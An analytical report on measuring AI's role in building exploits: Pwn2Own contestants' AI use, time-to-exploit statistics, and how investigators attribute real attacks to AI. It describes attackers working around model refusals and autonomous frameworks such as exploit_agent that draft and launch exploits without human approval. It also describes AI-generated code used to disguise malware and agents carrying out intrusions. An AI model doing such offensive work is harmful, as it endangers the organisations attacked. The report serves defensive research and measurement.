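The best information comes from a Trend Micro researcher who asked contestants in Berlin about AI. The researcher took part in the disclosure sessions, where winners explain their exploits to the organiser. All of the contestants had used a language model for something. Nearly all had used one for the white paper, and teams that did not speak English found it useful for translation. Many had used a coding agent to search for bugs, with a high rate of false alarms. Some had used AI mainly to develop the exploit, particularly to hide the attack from security software.

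These answers cover only some of the contest's AI targets, such as coding assistants, and not the browsers and operating systems, where chains are hardest to build. According to Trend Micro's full report on Berlin, AI assistance was the norm, but a few teams worked entirely without it. That claim is a little weaker than "all" and probably more accurate for the whole contest.

If nearly everybody uses AI for something, an "AI-assisted win" is almost no evidence that AI did most of the technical work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance AI did most of that work on a winning chain. If it did, the chance that the team reports using AI is perhaps 95%. If it didn't, the chance is still 90%, because the team probably used AI to write its white paper. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the team's report raises the observer's estimate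 from 20% to only 21%. A statement that AI had found the sandbox escape, or had joined the parts of the chain, would be much stronger evidence.

Contestants have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. A company that sells AI security tools gains from crediting its product, while a researcher who lives off prize money may want to hide AI's role to protect a good method or a reputation. The Trend Micro researcher expects contestants to bring their own bug-finding systems next year, perhaps running on local models to prevent leaks. If they do use local models, AI companies would have no record of the work.

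Contest results also depend on which models contestants can get and which refusals they can work around. None of the contestants asked in Berlin reported using Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. In the researcher's own experiments, coding agents came very close to producing working exploits before flagging the conversation as a possible policy breach.

### Why collisions are hard to interpret

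Some people might expect collisions to reveal the use of AI, since teams that use similar models may find the same flaws. On the last day in Berlin, three of the nine results were collisions, involving a flaw that was already known or that another team had used, and one attempt failed. Among the AI targets, Trend Micro counts one collision in five attempts on OpenAI's Codex, two in four on Anthropic's Claude Code, one in four on Nvidia's Megatron Bridge and none in two on Cursor. In Ireland, a partial collision cost Xint half of the $300,000 prize.

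But collisions also become more common when more teams attack the same target. We can estimate the increase with a simple model in which a target has a fixed number of exploitable flaws, all equally easy to find, and each team finds one at random.

| Teams | Flaws within reach | Expected share of entries that repeat another team's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 7% |
| 8 | 20 | 16% |
| 4 | 10 | 14% |
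| 8 | 10 | 29% |

Doubling the number of teams affects the rate almost as much as halving the number of flaws they are likely to find. The number of teams could grow because a target is fashionable, and the number of likely flaws could shrink because every team's model searches the same places. If the rate climbs from 7% to 15%, an observer can't tell which happened without knowing how many teams prepared an attack, including those that ZDI turned away and those that withdrew. Trend Micro says there were more withdrawals in Berlin than expected, but declines to speculate about why.

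Late entries are also more likely to collide because earlier ones have used up some of the flaws, so the rate on Berlin's last day, three in nine, probably overstates the rate for the whole contest. Even a well-measured rise in collisions would be evidence only about finding flaws, because two teams that start from the same bug can do very different amounts of the remaining work by hand.

### The chains that never reach the stage

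No team registered to attack the iPhone 17 at Pwn2Own Ireland, although ZDI offered $300,000 for a remote exploit. This is weak evidence that nobody could build one. Someone with such a chain may have a better offer, and if they bring it to Pwn2Own, ZDI takes ownership of the exploit and the vendor fixes the flaws.

The same is true of Chrome. The top prize for it in Berlin was $175,000, while Google paid XBOW $250,000 for its AI-assisted chain (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). A researcher can't normally collect both in full, since a flaw the vendor already knows about no longer counts as new at the contest. Timing was also an obstacle, because XBOW finished its chain in August, after the Berlin contest, and the contest in Ireland had no category for desktop browsers.

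So an observer can learn little from a contest without AI-built chains, but could learn a lot from one that includes such a chain, depending on how it was built. Suppose a company entered an exploit and said that its system had built it unattended. The judge could confirm that the exploit worked on a patched target, but observers would still have only the company's word that nobody had helped the system.

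Even if the organiser had watched the AI work from start to finish, a single win would leave open how reliable such systems are. Imagine 40 companies that each let a system loose on the same browser, with a 5% chance of success each. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The audience would very probably see an AI win but would not see the 38 or so failures, because a team without a working exploit doesn't enter. To learn the success rate, the organiser would have to record the attempts before anyone knew their outcome.

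### A contest that would be informative

The easiest improvement would be a declaration. ZDI could add a page to its white paper on which contestants state, for each flaw and each step of the chain, whether a person or a model found it, wrote the code and made it reliable. They would list AI help with paperwork separately, so that translation isn't mistaken for hacking. The rules already require contestants to give truthful information when the organiser asks for it, and allow ZDI to disqualify those who lie. A false declaration would be hard to detect, but a company that made one would be risking its reputation.

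Contestants' work could be checked if they did it on machines that record every prompt, reply and command. The organiser would keep the records sealed until the vendor had fixed the flaws. A three-day event would be too short for this, since XBOW's chain alone took six days, so a logged phase of several weeks before the contest would be more realistic. Every team would get the same time and computing budget, and the organiser would publish the failures and withdrawals along with the wins.

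The contest would also need a control group of people who attack the same targets without AI. Otherwise a good result might only show that the targets were easy or the contestants excellent. The difficulty is getting enough teams. Suppose four of ten teams with AI build a full chain, and one of ten teams without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would still produce a split at least this favourable to AI about 15% of the time. With 30 teams in each group and the same success rates, that figure falls below 1%, but only 29 teams took part in Ireland altogether.

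When there are few teams, a better plan is for each team to attack some targets with AI and others without it, assigned at random. Comparing each team's results with and without AI removes much of the effect of differences in skill between teams. Because full chains are rare, the organiser could also score how many protective layers each attempt crossed. A separate group of AI systems would attack the same targets on the same budget without human help.

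The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA concluded in 2025, is a precedent for parts of this design. The contestants' systems had to work without human help and within a fixed budget. However, their task was to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and they could score without building an exploit chain.

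## Does faster exploitation of disclosed flaws show AI at work?

Unlike people who enter contests or claim bounties, most attackers avoid attention, but security companies collect traces of their attacks and publish a statistic called time to exploit, which measures how soon attackers use a flaw after the software's maker fixes it. It has fallen steeply since 2018. Most of the fall came before any model could build exploits reliably, although the Tom's Hardware headline *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* credits AI. The best-known average also depends mainly on zero-days. Data from the first half of 2026 hint that attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws that were already public, but include almost nothing about exploit chains.

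### How the figure depends on its definition

In its simplest form, the measure is a subtraction:

time to exploit = date of the first known attack − date of the fix

The result is negative if the attack came first. Many publishers use other dates, which can change even the sign of the result. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 8 March, and the software's maker releases a fix on 10 March. The flaw's CVE entry appears on 12 March, and on 20 March CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Counting to the first attack gives plus seven days from the public description, minus two from the fix and minus four from the CVE entry. Counting from the CVE entry to CISA's listing gives plus eight.

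Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time before or after a patch's release that attackers exploit a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and that Google estimates −7 days for 2025.

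The average is negative because it is counted from the release of the fix. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an early Mandiant study of 60 flaws, found that the fix came about nine days after disclosure on average. If that gap still held, an average of −7 days counted from the fix would be about +2 days counted from disclosure.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue, and reports the median for flaws of high and critical severity. This median would fall if CISA processed its cases faster, even if attackers changed nothing. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) also gives Rapid7's mean, which is more than five times the median because a few slow cases raise it.

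VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, measures the time from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of an attack (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* measures the time from disclosure to the first observed attack.

| Publisher | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fix | First known attack | Mean: 63 days (2018), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimated) |
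| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median: 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
| Rapid7, in CSO Online | Not stated separately for the mean | Exploitation | Mean: 61.0 days (2024), 28.5 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median: 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed attack | Mean: 745 days (2020), 44 (2025) |

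Zero Day Clock, the website behind the Tom's Hardware headline, uses yet another definition. It counts from publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest date on which any of its sources records an exploit. In a critique also titled *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), who works on Flashpoint's vulnerability database, found two incompatible definitions on the site, one ending with a confirmed attack and the other with the availability of an exploit. Working code can exist for months before anyone attacks with it, and some is never used in an attack.

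Confusing the publication of exploit code with an actual attack can badly distort the results. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a study from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, found that 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. In their final data, nearly two-thirds of the attack dates were still only the date a catalogue listed the flaw.

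### Why the average follows zero-days

Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They attack eight of them 5 days after the fix and two of them 60 days before it. The mean is

(8 × 5 − 2 × 60) / 10 = −8 days

and the median is 5 days. The following year could differ in either of two ways.

| Change | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 days | 5 days |
| Attackers need only 1 day for the eight known flaws | −11.2 days | 1 day |
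| One of the eight becomes a third zero-day, attacked 60 days before its fix | −14.5 days | 5 days |

Exploiting known flaws five times faster moves the mean by 3.2 days, while one more zero-day moves it by 6.5. Even if attackers exploited all eight known flaws at the moment of the fix, the mean would only fall to −12, because an attack on an already fixed flaw can't have a negative value. Google's average is therefore below zero only because some attacks preceded the fix.

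The median works better in this example, but it fails when zero-days are in the majority. Help Net Security's article on the 2023 data counts 97 zero-days among Mandiant's 138 exploited flaws. The median flaw is therefore a zero-day, and changes in how fast the 41 n-days were exploited would hardly affect the median. Zero Day Clock sets negative values to zero before it calculates medians, so the median of such a list would be exactly zero. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy argue that an overall mean mixes two populations, and they report the two separately.

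Very late attacks also inflate a mean. Metrick and colleagues mention flaws from 2010 and 2012 that attackers first used in 2019. A single nine-year delay adds about 55 days to the mean of 60 flaws. Mandiant's next studies covered only flaws disclosed in the years under study. For example, SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* mentions 246 from 2021 and 2022. That excludes nine-year delays, so some of the fall since 2018 may come from how Mandiant selected the flaws.

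### Where "44 days" and "24 hours" come from

Mandiant and Flashpoint have both reported an average time to exploit of 44 days, but for different years. Mandiant's figure covers 2020 and early 2021, according to SoS-VO. Flashpoint's covers 2025, and its averages for 2020 and 2021 are 745 and 518 days. So for roughly the same period, Flashpoint's average is more than ten times Mandiant's.

Flashpoint's average falls every year, through 405, 296 and 115 days, to 44. A series that groups flaws by year of disclosure will fall like this even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the first attack on a flaw is equally likely to come at any time in the 1,500 days after disclosure, whatever year that is. At the end of 2025, an analyst can see every attack on flaws from mid-2020, and finds an average delay of 750 days. For flaws from mid-2025, the analyst sees only attacks that came within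 about 180 days, and finds an average of 90 days, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) notes that Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year of their CVE entry. The paper applies the same method to a European database and fits a curve on which the median time to exploitation falls below one day in 2026 and below one hour in 2030. The recent end of such a curve is too low because later attacks on recent flaws are not yet in the data. The early end can be too high if the attack dates come from catalogues. CISA's catalogue began in November 2021, so a flaw from mid-2019 that attackers used immediately would appear to have gone unexploited for more than two years. Jericho similarly objects to Zero Day Clock's fall from 2.3 years to 1.6 days on the grounds that almost nobody systematically tracked exploited flaws in 2018.

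The "24 hours" figure has weaker evidence. Flashpoint writes that weaponisation "can happen in under 24 hours" but gives no data for this. The fastest cases do take less than a day, but they already did before large language models could write exploits. Metrick and colleagues found two flaws that attackers exploited within hours of the fix in 2018–19. In the 2023 data, attackers used 12% of the n-days within a day, or about five of 41, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. None of these sources supports 24 hours as a typical time.

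### Did AI cause the fall?

The main problem with this claim is timing. Information Security Buzz gives averages of 32 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023, so Google's figure had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by the end of 2023. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, no model succeeded regularly until Mythos Preview in April 2026. Google's figures for 2024 and 2025 also predate that. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, Kutscher (2026) does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

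Even before AI could build exploits, it could have saved attackers some time. Rapid7 reports that attackers used it in 2025 to automate reconnaissance and fix faulty malware. VulnCheck tracked over 14,400 public exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and linked much of the growth in such exploits to AI-generated code, although some of that code doesn't work. This help might explain a small part of the latest decline, but it can't explain a trend that was already under way in 2021.

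It is not clear that attackers became faster at exploiting known flaws between 2018 and 2023. In the study by Metrick and colleagues, about 25 of the 60 flaws were n-days. Attackers exploited roughly seven of them (28%) within a week of the fix and 16 (64%) within a month. CPO Magazine's figures for 2023 are 29% and 56%. The samples are small and Mandiant selected them differently, but the comparison gives no sign of a general acceleration. Very late attacks did become less common. At least a quarter of the earlier n-days went unused for over six months, compared with only two in the 2023 data, though some late attacks on the 2023 flaws may not have happened yet when Mandiant did its count.

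Greater use of zero-days accounts for more of the decline. Their share of Mandiant's cases rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. Schneier's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes a similar finding from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But the number of exploited zero-days fell from 98 in 2023 to 75 in 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Google Reports 75 Zero-Days Exploited in 2024*, then rose to 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

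The average may have kept falling because attackers used zero-days for longer before anyone noticed. Kutscher discusses the −7 days in connection with spies who break into VPN equipment and routers, which can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a tool for such break-ins, went undetected for an average of 393 days. A spy who secretly exploits a flaw for a year lowers the average a great deal, whether or not they use AI.

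Better detection has the same effect. Suppose investigators first see an attack five days after a fix, then search older logs and find another from 30 days before the fix. The value for that flaw changes from +5 to −30, although the attackers did nothing differently. CPO Magazine suggests that improved tools may have revealed how common zero-days had always been.

Attackers can also save time by using other people's code. Flashpoint attributes faster exploitation to published exploits, which attackers combine with search engines for internet-connected devices to reach many victims within hours. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers used within two days of exploit or demonstration code being released, all before the end of 2019. But public code doesn't reliably lead to attacks. Mandiant found no consistent link between when an exploit was released and when it was used in 2023,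 and 72% of the flaws with public code had no known attacks.

Finally, attackers may be choosing easier targets. Rapid7 found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier. The number of published flaws in which software fails to require a login, which are very convenient for attackers, more than tripled over the same period. When easily exploited flaws make up more of the total, the typical attack comes sooner after disclosure even if nobody has become better at writing exploits.

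### Is there a break in 2026?

If AI has begun to speed up attacks, disclosed flaws (n-days) should be exploited faster after April 2026. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year are the most detailed available. Garrity concludes from them that early exploitation is holding steady, because attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

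But that total includes zero-days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, has a chart that separates them. It also has a second breakdown that adds up to 884, the number of exploited flaws that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives for all of 2025.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025, full year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
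| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

Attackers used almost as many flaws 1–31 days after publication in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Excluding the first row, the share used within the first month rose from 13% to 20%. This is the best evidence so far that attackers have become faster with known flaws. It is easy to miss because the first row moved the other way. An average dominated by zero-days could have risen, and people might have concluded that attackers were slowing down.

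AI is only one possible explanation. VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVE entries than in the previous six months, so attackers had more new flaws to exploit. In 2025, the 1–31 day group averaged 40 flaws per half-year. A 45% increase would bring that to 58, leaving 17 of the 75 unexplained. The two halves of 2025 may also have differed widely, and a few campaigns against WordPress plugins could account for 17 flaws. Differences in coverage add further doubt, since Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists only 239 exploited flaws for the same six months, compared with VulnCheck's 495.

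The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days is weaker evidence than the change in the second row. Part of the fall comes from a smaller share of flaws that attackers first used after two to four years. The median can fall when attackers ignore old flaws, even if they get no faster at exploiting new ones.

The timing doesn't settle whether AI was involved either. VulnCheck combines all six months into one figure, so the increase could have begun in January. Mythos Preview was not open to the public, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July. If attackers began to buy that kind of skill openly in July, the effect would first appear in data for the second half of the year.

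A Rapid7 (2026) press release about the second quarter sounds more dramatic, but it makes two different claims. Its subheading says that newly exploited vulnerabilities "jumped from 8% to 40%", while the text describes them as "jumping by up to 40%". An increase of up to 40% could largely reflect the doubling in published high-severity flaws that Rapid7 reports over the year.

Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. But this comparison is about how flaws are found, and attackers could use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found without it.

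### Speed against websites and skill with chains

Even a clear acceleration after April would be weak evidence that AI can build full exploit chains. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, account for a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 data, and most of those flaws are in WordPress plugins. An attacker can often exploit a plugin with a single web request and has no browser sandbox to escape.

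Two flaws from 2023 illustrate the difference. One let attackers bypass the login of a WordPress payment plugin, and they used it soon after an exploit became available. The other, a memory-corruption flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, attracted immediate attention and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant explained that exploiting the Fortinet flaw required getting past several memory protections, which made an exploit slower to build and less reliable. Building a browser chain requires solving this kind of problem several times.

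In Google's data for 2024, about 90% of the chains made of several zero-days targeted mobile devices, according to The Hacker News. Such attacks are rare in statistics full of flaws in WordPress plugins and VPN equipment, so an AI that halved the time needed to build an iPhone chain might not visibly change the overall average.

Time-to-exploit data also don't show whether flaws were exploited as a chain, because analysts record each flaw separately. If a spy uses three zero-days together 60 days before their fixes, the data contain three values of −60, the same as for three unrelated attacks with the same timing. Longer chains therefore count more heavily in the average.

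### A better measure

A more useful statistic would cover only n-days for which no exploit code was public when the attack began. Zero-days belong in a separate table, because the date of a fix doesn't show how long the attackers needed to build their exploit. Excluding flaws with public code removes the cases in which attackers copied someone else's work. In the remaining cases, attackers had to study a fix, work out the flaw and write an exploit, and an AI could speed up that task. Anthropic's study of n-days showed that models can already do this in the laboratory.

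The analyst would then group the attacks by how many flaws each one needed, and note which protective layers it crossed. For a chain, the analyst should measure the time to exploit from the last fix, because the flaws are not all public until then. If fixes for three flaws come out on 1, 10 and 20 May, and an attack that needs all three follows on 25 May, the time to exploit is 5 days. Counting each flaw separately would give 24, 15 and 5 days, and a misleading average of nearly 15.

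The analyst could account for attacks that haven't happened yet by reporting the share of fixed flaws that attackers used within 30 days of the fix, and including only flaws fixed at least 30 days ago. Attackers would then have had the same amount of time to use each month's flaws. The calculation should also include flaws that nobody attacked. Otherwise a month with many new flaws could look like a month with faster attackers.

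Flaws with public exploit code from the first day would make a good comparison group for flaws without it. More scanning and better detection should affect both groups, whereas an AI that writes exploits should matter most where attackers have no code to copy. For example, the share of flaws attacked within 30 days might rise from 10% to 11% for flaws with public code, and from 2% to 4% for flaws without it. The first share grew by a factor of 1.1 and the second by a factor of 2. Dividing 2 by 1.1 leaves a factor of about 1.8 for causes that affect only the second group. AI would be the leading explanation, although attackers might also be sharing more code privately.

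The public data are not good enough for this yet. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated fix for only 590 of the 3,758 exploited flaws they examined, and only 875 of their attack dates came from the first detection by a monitoring system. Both gaps would be easy to close. Software makers could publish the date of each fix in machine-readable form, and CISA could publish the date of the first known attack on each flaw as well as the date it listed the flaw. Jericho points out that the agency must know the earlier date in some cases, and that publishing it would help defenders without helping attackers.

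Exploit chains are hard to assess this way because there are so few cases. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded only 75 flaws that attackers first used 1–31 days after publication, and only some of those would have lacked public code. The number used in a chain across several layers may be close to zero. If the count rose from one such chain to three in a year, nobody could tell a trend from chance, and examining the three exploits individually would make more sense.

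## Can investigators tell that AI built an exploit used in a real attack?

An investigator who recovers an exploit can run it in a laboratory to see which flaws it uses and which layers it crosses. Finding out who made it is much harder, because a working exploit does the same thing whoever wrote it. Investigators still attributed several attacks to AI in 2026. Their evidence ranged from unusually helpful comments in a script to an AI developer's own records of what its models had done. Only records of that kind can reliably show who built an exploit.

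Building an exploit chain involves three jobs: finding the flaws, writing the code that exploits them, and joining the parts. A single exploit needs only the first two. A person and a model can divide these jobs in any way, and XBOW's Chrome chain is one example. The table ranks four kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest, by how much they reveal about who did which job.

| Evidence | Who found the flaw? | Who wrote the exploit? | Who joined the parts? |
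|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider's logs | Clear, if the search took place in the logged sessions | Clear | Clear, if the work took place in the logged sessions |
| Tools captured from attackers | Sometimes clear, from prompts and saved records | Often clear | Sometimes clear |
| Traces in the exploit's code | Hardly any information | Suggests that AI wrote or edited the text | Hardly any information |
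| Behaviour during the intrusion | No information, unless the search happens during the attack | No information, unless the writing happens during the attack | Suggests who ran the attack, not who prepared it |

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of 289 reported attacks since 2023, uses a similar ranking. It counts AI use as "confirmed" if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it based on evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts. The next level down, "strong", is for cases where a security firm infers AI use from signs such as AI-written code. By mid-November 2026 the list had 146 confirmed cases, 110 strong ones and 33 suspected ones.

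These grades measure whether attackers used AI at all, which is much easier to determine than whether AI built an exploit. In 197 of the 289 cases, AI only assisted a human. The share of cases in which AI did attack work itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026, but the list counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from greater interest in the subject. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

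### Traces in the code

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. According to the report, prominent criminals were working together and planned to use the exploit on a large scale. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page.

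Google's analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and exploit it. They based this on the structure and content of the script, which had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and many tutorial-style comments. The script also included an invented score for the flaw on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities.

Of these traces, the score is probably the strongest evidence of AI use. Official scores normally appear when a flaw enters the public catalogues, and this flaw was not yet in any of them. A person could have calculated a score with the public formula, but would have had little reason to put it in an attack script. Language models learn from large numbers of published exploits that include scores, so a model could easily have added one even though this flaw had no official score.

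All of this is evidence about who wrote the script. The criminals could still have found the flaw themselves, or bought it, and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google has a separate argument about the discovery, based on the type of flaw. The program's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the two-factor check. Automatic bug-finding tools mostly look for crashes and dangerous handling of input, so they tend to miss logic errors like this one. Language models are better at comparing what code does with what its author seems to have intended. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but people who read code carefully find logic errors too.

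Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI found the flaw that a criminal's script exploits. The script has a 90% chance of looking AI-written if AI found the flaw, and a 60% chance if a person did, because many criminals now let a chatbot write their code. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning that the script looks AI-written raises the estimate from 20% to only 27%.

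It is also uncertain whether the exploit ever worked in an attack. Google wrote that it may have prevented the exploit's use by discovering it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals made errors that probably interfered with the exploit. The script was also far from a full exploit chain, because it used one flaw to remove one of two login checks and the attacker still needed a valid password.

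Attackers can hide such traces by deleting the comments or asking the model to leave them out. Compilation, which translates a program into processor instructions, discards comments and usually removes many of the names the programmer chose. The first part of a browser exploit is often JavaScript, which people can read in principle, but attackers tend to compress or scramble it. The later parts, which attack the operating system, are often compiled. An uncompiled Python script with all its comments is about the best evidence an investigator could hope for.

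The traces can also point to AI when a person did the difficult work. A researcher with poor English may have a chatbot tidy up and document an exploit they wrote themselves, much as Pwn2Own contestants do with their white papers. An attacker could add clumsy comments to look like an amateur with a chatbot.

Google's report describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain filler code that Google's analysts think an AI model generated to make the programs look harmless. In CANFAIL, comments label blocks of code that the program never uses. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving time in 32 places for no useful purpose. These traces were easy to recognise, but attackers can also ask a model to write code in a different style.

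Software that classifies code as human-written or AI-written would make the inspection faster, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose investigators collect 1,000 exploits, of which AI wrote 50. A detector recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the other 950. (These numbers are also invented.) It flags 45 exploits correctly and 38 by mistake, so a flagged exploit has only a 54% chance of being AI-written:

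45 / (45 + 38) ≈ 54%

A detector's error rate measured on student homework or ordinary business software might not apply to exploits, which are short, full of unusual numbers and often deliberately scrambled. If a person worked out the method and a model wrote the code, neither "human" nor "AI" is the right label for the exploit, and even a perfect detector would identify only who wrote the code.

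### Captured tools

Attackers sometimes leave their own servers unprotected, which lets investigators see how they work. Google Threat Intelligence Group described such a find in the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The subtitle refers to AI agents that carry out attacks. Two months earlier, Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

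The server held a framework called exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the framework was connected to several language models, including leading commercial models and some that ran locally. It continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified the flaw that a patch had probably repaired, it drafted an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person.

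Google's analysts also found data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, small programs that give an intruder lasting control of a web server. Other scripts removed web shells left by rival attackers. Data about the victims suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

A configuration file had comments in Russian. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes one that labels the models' access keys "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Riley quotes another, an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a chatbot's instruction to the person it was helping, so an AI may also have written part of the framework.

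This is much better evidence than comments in a script, because investigators can see what information the models received, what they had to produce, and that the framework did not require a person's approval before it attacked. It is fairly clear that the models wrote the exploits, though the patches showed them where to look for the flaws. Google expects attackers to prefer working from patches to searching for zero-days, because a patch contains a limited amount of code. Nothing in Riley's or Markovic's account suggests that the framework joined several flaws into a chain.

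The connection between the framework and the stolen data is weaker. The operator could have stolen some or all of it by guessing passwords, and the word "pilot" suggests that the framework was still being tested. Many AI-written exploits also fail, and Markovic mentions that defenders face a flood of them "that are claimed to work but don't". To show that exploit_agent broke into a particular website, investigators would have to match a draft on the server with requests in that website's logs.

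Other attackers use frameworks that security testers built for legitimate work and that anyone can download. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Riley reports that another, CAIRN, turned up in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and that somebody used a customised version of a third, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia.

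Such frameworks can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics when the target responds unexpectedly. Investigators who find one on a server know that the attacker could automate parts of an attack, but they don't know which parts the AI carried out unless the framework's records have survived.

A captured prompt can also come from an attack in which AI had no known part in the exploit. In September, SiliconANGLE described such a case from another Google report. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled an autonomous framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt, instructions and some playbooks prepared in advance. The framework searched the systems for valuable data, solved its own technical problems and switched internet addresses without an operator. The AI was highly autonomous, but investigators credited it only with work done after the break-in.

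Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run. Google's May report describes PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that contains a fixed prompt for Google's Gemini model. It sends the model a description of the screen, and the model replies with the next tap or swipe. *AI Hacking Incidents* counts malware that calls a language model as evidence for a "confirmed" case. But the AI here operates a phone that already has the malicious app installed, and Google does not say that the AI broke any of the phone's sandboxes.

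### Behaviour during the intrusion

Investigators without the attacker's tools or readable code can still use the victim's logs, which record the commands and when they arrived. An intruder who adapts to every reply at the speed of a script is likely to be an AI agent, because an ordinary script sends the same commands whatever the target replies, and a person who adapts needs time to read and type.

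The security company Sysdig used this kind of reasoning in a case that ZeroHunt, an anonymous blog, retells. The attack began with a flaw in Marimo, a notebook program for Python. The attacker then opened eight short remote sessions on a machine inside the network and copied a table of passwords and other credentials from a database. This took less than an hour. Sysdig concluded that an AI agent was reading the output of each command and choosing the next one.

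That conclusion is about what happened after the break-in. The agent may have received the Marimo exploit from a person or a public website.

The same gap exists in a better-known case. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which looks for security flaws in other organisations' systems and reports them free of charge, was itself hacked in September 2026. Its incident team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as "DIVD was hacked in an attack involving AI agents".

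The attackers chained two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, a program for handling support requests. The first, described on the security company Intruder's vulnerability-tracking page *CVE-2026-102489* (2026), let someone without an account run code with the Zammad program's limited rights. The second, described in Intruder's *CVE-2026-102490* (2026), raised those rights to root, which means complete control of the server. DIVD's team wrote the catalogue descriptions of both flaws, and on 2 October CISA listed them as exploited, so the number of flaws and the layers they crossed are well established.

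AI's role in the attack on DIVD is less certain. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an agent gained root access within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. Intruder's pages give a similar account, but an AI generated that part of the text. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) also describes the attack as AI-powered. All these accounts appear to come from DIVD's announcement, so they count as one source.

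The speed is weaker evidence than it looks. A few seconds is too fast for somebody typing commands, but a script that a person wrote beforehand would be just as fast. The speed also suggests that the exploit was ready before the attack started, because finding two unknown flaws and learning to exploit them normally takes much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed ten hours for the WordPress chain in July. So even if an agent carried out the whole attack on DIVD, investigators couldn't tell from its behaviour that day who had found the Zammad flaws or chained them together.

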